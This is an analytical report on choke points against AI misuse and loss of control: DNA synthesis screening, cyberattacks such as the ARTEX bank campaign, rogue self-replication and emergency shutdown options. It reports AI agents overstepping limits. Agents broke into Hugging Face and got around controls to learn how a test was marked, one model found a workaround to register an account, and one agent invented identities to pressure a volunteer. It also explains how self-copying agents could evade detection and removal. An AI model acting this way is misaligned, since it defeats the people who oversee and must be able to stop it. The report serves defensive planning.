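An open-weight model lets its user avoid an online service's checks, but some harms also require things no model can supply, such as a physical material or a bank account. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer equally well whether they used an unfiltered model or a filtered chatbot.

Blocking misuse at a step after the model works only if attackers cannot easily do that step themselves and someone checks the people who request it. DNA synthesis comes closest to meeting both conditions.

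### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that synthesize it to a requested sequence, and someone making a virus from its published genetic code would need such DNA too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key place to intercept misuse because it turns a digital sequence into physical material.

Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers usually screen orders in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

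Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, and the count weights tiny firms and market leaders equally. Still, control over DNA synthesis is much more dispersed than it was among the spammers' banks, so synthesis is a choke point mainly in the sense that many routes pass through it.

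Suppliers that screen can also miss dangerous orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's voluntary screening consortium. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a protein to keep its function but no longer resemble anything in the databases. Major suppliers have updated their methods, but those methods still vary in how well they detect such designs.

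### What the rules require

On 5 November 2026, the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with this funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on suppliers' own claims.

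| Place | Instrument | Who must screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
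| United Kingdom | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | None |

The US policy is enforced through federal grants, which a group that wants a weapon doesn't have. The policy will affect such a group only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers, and nothing requires them to. Some legitimate work also falls outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

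王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts from biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short for screening. Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

A law could cover the remaining customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking Congress for such a requirement. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) adds that leaders of American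 DNA suppliers signed too. The AI companies give up little by supporting the requirement, but the suppliers would have to pay for the screening.

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They argue that rules for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. Attackers could still look for a supplier among the rest, so covering half of all orders may not halve the risk. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of suppliers at about 34% and proposes adding screening to the US–China AI talks. China has no national screening rule, but some of its largest suppliers have joined the voluntary consortium.

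*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who tried three at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that missed it, but a 98% chance that at least one would flag it. A flag helps only if someone who can act learns of it before the DNA is used, so reporting suspicious orders matters as well as refusing them.

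### A trial with 153 novices

An attacker who gets the materials still needs practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire that skill. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use leading models with their safety classifiers switched off.

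In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. That difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

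The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent virologists within eight weeks, even though they scored well on written tests. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

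The trial cannot give a rate for later models, which may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences or guide users better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They did not test trained biologists. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial does not show whether AI could help someone get past a DNA supplier's checks. If later models teach laboratory skills better, more will depend on those checks.

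### Why hacking has no equivalent

A hacker can enter a network through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. None of these methods requires ordering anything from a supplier who could refuse, and hackers can copy their tools for free.

A particular attack may have its own weak point. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals and spread to about 150 countries. Before attacking a machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if it got a reply. A security researcher registered the address for about $10 and halted most of the spread. New versions without the check soon appeared.

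Microsoft had released a repair, or patch, for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. AI makes such delays more dangerous by speeding up attacks based on published patches. Suppose that every 15 days, half of the machines still unpatched receive the repair. The share still exposed when an attack is ready after 30 days, or after three, is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30/15} = 25\%, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3/15} \approx 87\%.$$

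To get back to 25%, defenders would have to patch ten times as fast. Automatic updates can do that, but they can also cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. An organisation that cannot tolerate such a failure has good reason to test updates first, even though testing leaves it exposed to attack for longer.

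Much commercial software depends on free components that a few volunteers maintain. A maintainer who repairs a flaw protects everyone who installs the new version, so paying for more maintainers may help far more people than strengthening a single company's defences. AI can help maintainers find flaws, but it also adds to their work. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Attackers can also target maintainers. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in the compression tool XZ Utils, planted by someone who had spent about two years winning its maintainer's trust.

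Cloud hosts can protect thousands of customers at once by patching the systems they share, and can require customers to use a second login factor. They can also shut down servers that attackers rent, although the attackers may then switch to hijacked home routers or a host that ignores complaints.

Operators of power stations and water plants often cannot stop their equipment to install a patch. They can instead keep the controls separate from the office network, store backups offline and practise working by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours, partly by going to the substations and closing the circuit breakers manually. Closing the breakers by hand would have worked just as well if an AI agent had carried out the attack.

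### Following the money

After breaking in, a ransomware attacker still has to collect the ransom. In 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, through an old remote-access account that had no second login factor. The company paid them 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Investigators traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger and recovered 63.7 bitcoin a month later. Spies and saboteurs who don't ask for money leave no such payment to trace.

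Fraud usually requires a transfer to an account that the criminal can use. Banks have to identify the people who open accounts, watch for unusual transfers and report suspicious ones. US banks generally have 30 days to file a report, so the reports mostly help later investigations. To protect the victim, a bank has to delay or refuse the payment.

Payment checks can help stop fraud without recognising that AI played a part. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. The employee then sent about $25 million to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. Holding the first payment to each new account, or having a second employee confirm it by calling a known number, would have given the firm another chance to discover the fraud.

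British and EU banks now compare the recipient's name with the name on the account before many transfers. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's companies split the cost, which gives companies a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts among their own.

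Criminals get around identity checks by using "money mules", real people who lend or sell their accounts. They may also move the money into cryptocurrency. Tighter checks would catch more criminals but also delay more legitimate payments and cause some honest customers to lose their accounts.

### Agents that need resources

An agent that copies itself to new machines needs computing power, which costs money. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $14,400 a month. If the agent rents one, the cloud company can ask for identification when the account opens, and the cloud and payment companies can review the account each time a bill comes due. The evidence that models could not reliably pass cloud identity checks is encouraging, but an agent could pay or deceive a person into opening the account.

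Payment checks also have to let legitimate agents buy things. In September 2025, Google announced a protocol in which an agent's purchase carries a signed record of what the user authorised. If such records become common, sellers could treat an agent's payment without one as suspicious.

None of this stops an agent that steals what it needs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to buy anything. Against such an agent, protecting access keys and watching for unexpected computing work matter more than checking payments.

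### When the later step disappears

Making a fake intimate image requires no materials, and the maker may not want money, so the main remaining control is over the image's spread. Since May 2026, a US law has required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Others may have seen and copied the image before it is removed, and the law does little about copies sent in private messages.

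A government weapons programme can make its own DNA instead of ordering it, and benchtop synthesisers let ordinary laboratories do the same. The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements* announces sales in Latin America, South Korea and Japan of a machine that makes short DNA strands within hours. Such machines help researchers who are far from a supplier, but they bypass the outside company that would have checked the order.

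Under the new US policy, certified manufacturers will have to sell machines that block any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, according to NTI. The rule does not cover machines already in laboratories. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science these could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but does not require it, so unscreened machines may remain in use for years.

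## Localised, distributed and fluid threats

The old synthesisers are hard to take out of use partly because they are spread across many laboratories with different owners. If one company owned them all, a single order could do it. AI threats also vary in how easily they can be shut down. A *localised* threat runs on machines that one operator or one government can reach. A *distributed* threat runs on many machines with different owners or in different countries. A *fluid* threat moves to another model, provider or machine when it loses access to one. A threat can be both distributed and fluid, and a localised one can become either.

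### Three comparisons

| Threat | Who can see it | Who has authority | How fast it regrows | How to know it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inside its developer's data centre | The developer | The developer | Only if someone restarts it | The developer accounts for every copy |
| Copies on rented or hijacked machines | Each host sees its own machines | Each owner, host and government separately | Possibly within hours | Long searches find nothing |
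| State weapons programme | Intelligence agencies, sometimes | That state; others can only apply pressure or force | Over years | Inspectors account for sites, staff and materials |
| Many lone actors | Suppliers and acquaintances | Police in each country | Whenever someone new starts | Nobody can know |
| Banned user who stays with one provider | That provider | That provider | When the user opens a new account | No linked account appears |
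| User who moves between providers | Each provider sees a part | Each provider, for its own service | Within minutes or hours | Police find the person |

Someone who can see a distributed threat does not necessarily have the right to remove it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that a spying program called PlugX still contacted for instructions. Over six months, about 2.5 million other addresses in 170 countries connected to it. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could probably have cleaned many of the machines. Sekoia left the decision to each country, because sending the command meant altering other people's computers. French police then led a clean-up with several partners, and the FBI obtained warrants to delete the program from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

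A localised threat can also be hard to detect or stop. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in an illegal biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned its scale only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Even then, they could only press Moscow to end it. But such a programme has buildings, budgets and specialists. Inspectors can check these, and a government that gives the programme up would need years to rebuild it.

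A lone actor may leave very little evidence. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, investigators took about seven years to prepare charges against an army scientist, who killed himself before they could file them. Arresting one lone actor also does not stop the next. It makes sense to focus on a state programme itself, but against lone actors, a check that they all encounter, such as screening by DNA suppliers, will probably work better because it can stop people whom nobody suspects.

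### The attack on South Korean banks

A recent example of the third comparison is a campaign from late September to early October 2026, in which someone broke into a series of South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces the campaign to servers that the attacker had left partly open to the public.

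ARTEX is a Chinese program, free at the time, that automates penetration testing, the search for ways into a network. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), it connects to outside AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so its user can switch models and keep the tool.

The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) summarises the set-up CrowdStrike found. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, which can send requests to other companies' models. One server hosted ARTEX, another in Hong Kong was the main base, and nine proxy addresses helped carry the traffic.

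No company in this arrangement was well placed to see the whole attack. If the attacker used a reseller, DeepSeek would have seen the reseller's account. The other developers would have seen a few sessions each. The banks saw break-ins from addresses that mostly served to hide the source. Police had identified 28 of these addresses, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). CrowdStrike could reconstruct the campaign because the open folders held session histories, configuration files and a request for a résumé that listed the campaign's results, but a more careful attacker would have left much less evidence.

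Authority was just as scattered, because the models came from China and the United States, the main server was in Hong Kong, and the victims were in South Korea. InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms* describes a much wider spread, in which a Chinese-linked espionage group relayed its traffic through more than 150 devices in 36 countries.

It is not known whether any provider banned the attacker during the campaign, so this may not be a case of someone switching models after a ban. But a ban by one provider would have done little to hinder the attacker, who already had several models running. ARTEX's developer stopped distributing the tool after the attacks, which may not have achieved much more. Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* points out that copies already downloaded can still circulate. On 29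 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that an espionage group had used the same tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

The attacker could not replace the target. The attacker entered one bank through a service that lets loan brokers check on applications, and another through a system for employees' phones. Securing those two systems would have blocked these routes whichever model was behind the attack. The attacker also needed a buyer for the stolen data, and asked an AI tool for help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. Korean regulators are considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from the internet so that banks can use more AI in their defence, although more connections could also give attackers more ways in.

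Catching the attacker would end this particular threat, but that is hard to do. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* reports that Logpresso, a Seoul security company, traced the Telegram name in the résumé to an online community run by a group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients. Logpresso cautioned that the link did not prove who carried out the attacks, or that only one person was involved.

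### A simple model of regrowth

A threat that copies itself adds another difficulty, because removal has to keep pace with growth. The model below is an illustration, not a forecast. Copies multiply at rate *r*, and responders remove the copies they can reach at rate *d*. A share *u* of new copies lands where no one can act, for example with a host that ignores complaints in a country that refuses to help. If *R* is the number of copies within reach and *U* the number out of reach, their daily changes are

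$$R' = (1-u)\,r\,(R+U) - d\,R, \qquad U' = u\,r\,(R+U).$$

If *u* is zero, removal wins whenever *d* exceeds *r*. If *u* is above zero and spare machines remain, the copies out of reach keep producing new ones, and the total settles into growth at the rate

$$\lambda = \frac{(r-d)+\sqrt{(r-d)^2+4urd}}{2}.$$

As *d* increases, this falls towards *ur* but never below it. The table uses a growth rate of 10% a day.

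| Removal rate per day | All copies within reach | 20% of new copies out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 7 days | Doubles every 7 days |
| 10% | Stays level | Doubles every 16 days |
| 20% | Halves every 7 days | Doubles every 23 days |
| 50% | Halves every 2 days | Doubles every 29 days |
| Extremely fast | Disappears almost at once | Doubles every 35 days |

Removal still slows the spread considerably. In 90 days, one copy would become about 8,100 if nobody removed any. If responders immediately removed every copy within reach, one copy out of reach would become about six over the same period. But raising the removal rate from 50% a day to an extremely high one would add only six days to the doubling time, bringing it to 35 days. Halving either *r* or *u* at that point would double it to 70 days.

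Responders can reduce *r* by denying new copies the money, computing power and credentials they need. Criminals already steal credentials for similar purposes. CrowdStrike's August threat-hunting report (2026) described a 171% rise in crime aimed at cloud systems, including password theft and the abuse of AI models. To reduce *u*, governments would have to get more hosts and countries to agree to act on each other's requests.

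The model assumes that copies out of reach are permanent, which is too pessimistic. Some would stop when a bill went unpaid or an owner wiped the machine. If more than 2% of these copies stopped each day, giving them an average life of less than 50 days, removing the reachable copies quickly would be enough to shrink the population. The model is too optimistic in assuming that new copies land at random. A capable agent would look for hosts that ignore complaints, so *u* might rise as responders got faster elsewhere.

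Copies of a leading AI model would also run out of spare machines sooner than a computer virus does, because the model needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, while a virus can run on an office computer. This constraint will weaken as smaller models improve.

Responders have to search many machines over a long period to confirm that a distributed threat is gone. If they check 3,000 machines chosen at random from a million and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% carry a copy, but nearly 1,000 machines could still have one. If a single copy survives and the number of copies doubles every seven days, it takes ten weeks to reach 1,000. If the number doubles every 35 days, it takes almost a year, so responders who have slowed the growth have to keep watching for longer.

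### Conficker and Emotet

Responders have met these difficulties before with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. To receive instructions, each machine tried a list of 250 web domains that changed every day. Security companies, Microsoft and domain registries formed a group that calculated the names in advance and registered or blocked them. In March 2009 a new version began generating 50,000 names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com and the national ones, so the group needed registries around the world to cooperate.

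The response to Conficker largely kept the criminals from using the network, though in April they still sent out an update through direct connections between infected machines. Cleaning the machines went much worse. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, long after the attackers had abandoned them, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

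Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals, including ransomware groups. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of its servers and used them to send an update that uninstalled the program from infected machines on 25 April. For several months, Emotet seemed to be gone.

Emotet returned that November, when machines infected with a different program, TrickBot, began installing it. The police had reached nearly all of Emotet's machines, but not the TrickBot botnet or everyone who had Emotet's code. In the model's terms, a small part of the threat had stayed out of reach, and that part was enough to restart it.

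Emotet's later history is some evidence in favour of reducing *r*. Emotet spread mostly through macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. Emotet's operators tried other kinds of file, with less success, and the botnet became inactive in the spring of 2023. Other causes may have contributed, but the new setting worked even on machines that police could never have reached.

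Both botnets needed outside instructions, which gave responders something to seize. An AI agent with its own copy of the weights could keep making decisions without any control server.

### Rogue replication

Self-replicating AI agents were a theoretical concern in 2024, when METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, examined what would stop them from earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves until nobody could shut them down. It found no decisive barrier. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager to redirect payments, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could use front companies to get past customer checks, or run on gaming graphics cards. If they hid competently in many small clusters, authorities would probably fail to find most of them.

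The income estimate looks somewhat high for the United States alone. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for a year's rental of about 830 servers with eight H100s each. One server can run many copies of an agent at once.

At the time, no agent could do all this, but later tests show that agents have come closer. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills involved. The best model passed more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each. It could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. At the end of the year, the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from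 5% in 2023 to 60%.

Incidents in 2026 added evidence from real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how, during a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 registered an account for publishing software. The account required an email address, which required a phone number. After failing to get money for a phone number, the model found a free email provider that let it finish the registration. In a test by the UK institute, another agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

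Identity checks therefore look weaker than they did in 2024, but the failed attempt to get money suggests that payment is still an obstacle. All of these agents depended on their developers' machines to run the model. A population of copies that paid for its own computing elsewhere would be a further step.

Open-weight models have also changed how replication might begin. METR's scenario requires a capable model outside its developer's control. If open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier, a person could deliberately start a self-copying agent without any agent having to escape.

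### Detecting an agent from outside

If an agent escaped, outsiders might have to find it without help from its developer. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, intelligence and security and identified 12 traces that an agent outside human control might leave. They rated each trace by how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
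|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users, in which an AI system defies or manipulates people | High | High |
| Far more work than the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
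| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical habits, such as a preferred cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity too fast or continuous for a person | Medium | Low |

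The first trace has the most evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 conversations that users posted between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming, for example by deceiving users or getting around safeguards. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though heavier use of agents may account for part of that. This method only finds agents whose users post their conversations, so it might miss a copy running on a hijacked server.

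Several of the other traces have innocent explanations. A company may buy from fewer suppliers because a manager negotiated a discount, and ordinary software also runs all night. Bollinger and colleagues describe their framework as exploratory and untested against real incidents. They published it in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

### Must capable agents use an inference provider?

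Bollinger and colleagues consider the third trace the most reliable, because they expect an agent with frontier abilities to send every reasoning step through one of a few cloud companies. An observer on the network could see the connection but not the encrypted request. The volume of traffic alone is weak evidence, because much ordinary software contacts the same addresses. Such traffic would stand out on a water plant's control computer but probably not at a software company.

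An agent that is still inside its developer's data centre leaves no such trace. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, so only OpenAI could watch their reasoning. Resellers are another problem, because an observer would have to know that a reseller's unfamiliar address leads to DeepSeek.

Local models are the most serious exception, because they leave almost no outside trace. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 Hugging Face models modified to weaken their safeguards, with 43.1 million total downloads. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

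The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, has already been running language models offline. Genians, the South Korean security company that made the finding, describes signs of both use and experimentation, so the group may not yet rely on these models much. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) announced a ban on a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose users were trying to develop malware. There is no proof that those users belonged to Kimsuky, but a group with its own models could keep working after such a ban.

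The inference choke point therefore applies to threats that need abilities no open-weight model yet has. In recent comparisons of hacking ability, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Once they catch up, cost would not necessarily keep an agent on a commercial service. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would generate five million tokens a day, costing about $75. A server with eight H100s costs about $480 a day, so it is cheaper once seven such agents share it. Together they would need about 400 tokens a second, well within what such a server can produce with many current models.

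In the meantime, inference providers can still refuse service to an escaped agent as well as detect it. If an agent had just escaped with only an access key, the provider could stop it from reasoning by cancelling the key, unless the agent had already arranged a substitute.

### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It uses six levels to describe how far the evidence has progressed.

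| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
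| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. Its own analysis could support a higher rating, because it found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in the case of the agent with invented identities, and three indicators in one case are a mark of Level 4. The rating depends largely on whether an event has to show every mark of a level or only one. Developers have since disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour, some of which reached outside systems in similar ways, so Level 3 now seems easier to defend than Level 2.

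A shared scale could help governments agree on when to hold drills, demand reports or restrict a type of deployment. It would be less useful during an outbreak, because the levels measure how common and serious the behaviour has become, not how quickly one threat is spreading. If copies doubled every week, a single escape could produce more than 1,000 copies in ten weeks and still count as one incident.

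## Emergency response: who can switch off what

Responders to an AI emergency have to find its source, decide how much damage they will accept to stop it, contain the threat, remove it and restart whatever they switched off. Their options at each stage depend largely on who owns the machines involved.

### Finding the source

In July 2026, Hugging Face could shut out its intruders without knowing whose model was behind them. That information would matter much more to a government deciding whether another country had attacked it.

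*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. If China had launched the attack, Washington might threaten to retaliate, but if a rogue AI agent had, Washington would need China's help to shut down agents on Chinese machines, and a threat could jeopardise that help.

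In the exercise's second turn, set about a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computer systems for unknown reasons, according to RAND's full report. Real responders might not find out that soon. Even a week is a long wait, because at the 10% daily growth rate used earlier to model self-copying agents, the number of copies would roughly double in that time.

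Many players in the exercise thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted the government to prepare faster ways to analyse attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials might disagree than of whether a response would work.

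Some steps make sense whoever is responsible for an attack, such as isolating affected machines, cancelling stolen credentials and saving logs. Developers could search their own records whenever a victim reports an attack that looks automated. In July, such a search might have led OpenAI to its own agents days earlier. Searching developers' records would not find someone running an open-weight model privately.

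### How sure responders need to be

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Comparing costs gives a rough one. If a shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering when

$$p > \frac{C}{L},$$

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *C* is the cost of the shutdown and *L* is the loss it would prevent.

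Stopping a test on 10,000 chips for a day wastes about $600,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. If an escape would cost $100 million, the operator should stop the test whenever the probability of an escape is above 0.6%. If cutting a country's networks would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage from a real threat, the government would need to be more than 20% sure that the threat was real, and surer still if the shutdown might fail. An operator can therefore let software make small decisions such as stopping a test, but decisions as large as cutting a country's networks need people and better evidence.

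In his May 2026 framework, Gruetzemacher also considers what kind of threat responders face. In *accidental* loss of control, no system is trying to escape. For example, agents that manage different parts of an electricity grid might react to one another too fast for people to step in. For such cases, he recommends *circuit breakers*, which automatically stop or separate the systems and are easy to reset. US stock exchanges use one that halts trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7% in a day.

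In *adversarial* loss of control, the system works against the responders and adapts to what they do. Resetting quickly would give it another chance, so he recommends escalating in steps. More senior officials authorise each harsher step, and nobody relaxes a step until responders have verified that the threat is gone. His three classes of response apply to both kinds of loss of control.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
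|---|---|---|
| 0: up to a single facility | Automatic shutdown, limits on how fast agents act, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, defensive AI |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Government shutdown orders, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and denying computing power, with help from other countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

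Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm could itself be a disaster. The framework still lists shutdowns in several countries as a Class 2 circuit breaker, but he reserves them for extreme cases, such as when people are about to lose the ability to respond at all.

Responders may not know in the first hours whether they face an accident or an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got around controls, but apparently mainly to learn how a test was marked. Tripping a circuit breaker inside one data centre causes little enough disruption to be justified in either case. For interventions beyond a single data centre, the choice between a quick reset and a long shutdown depends on a diagnosis that may take days.

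Circuit breakers also need something to measure. Stock exchanges use an index, but there is no equivalent measure for loss of control, so an operator would have to use substitutes such as the amount of data leaving a site or repeated attempts to reach blocked addresses. A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016, China scrapped a new stock-market circuit breaker within a week because investors had rushed to sell before it tripped.

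### What each party can reach

| Scale | What can be switched off | Who can do it | Legal basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | Programs, credentials, network links, power | Its operator | Ownership | Lost work, and possibly lost evidence |
| One company | Every copy it hosts | The company; the European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market | Ownership and contracts; EU AI Act | Customers lose the service |
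| One country | Cloud sites, networks, power supply | The government, through the companies that run them | Emergency laws mostly written for other dangers | Disrupted payments, hospitals and communications |
| Several countries | Whatever each government can reach | Each government separately | National laws and voluntary cooperation | All of these, plus possible conflict between states |

An operator can stop the programs on a cluster within minutes if it knows where they are. In July, OpenAI needed nine days to find the last running version of its prototypes. Cutting the electricity from outside doesn't immediately shut down most large data centres, because they have batteries and diesel generators. Someone has to stop those too, which usually means going to the site or getting the operator's help.

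Some grid operators are gaining the ability to switch off large electricity users. A 2025 Texas law requires most new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, enough for about 54,000 H100s, to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off during a severe power shortage. The law is meant to prevent blackouts and doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous model.

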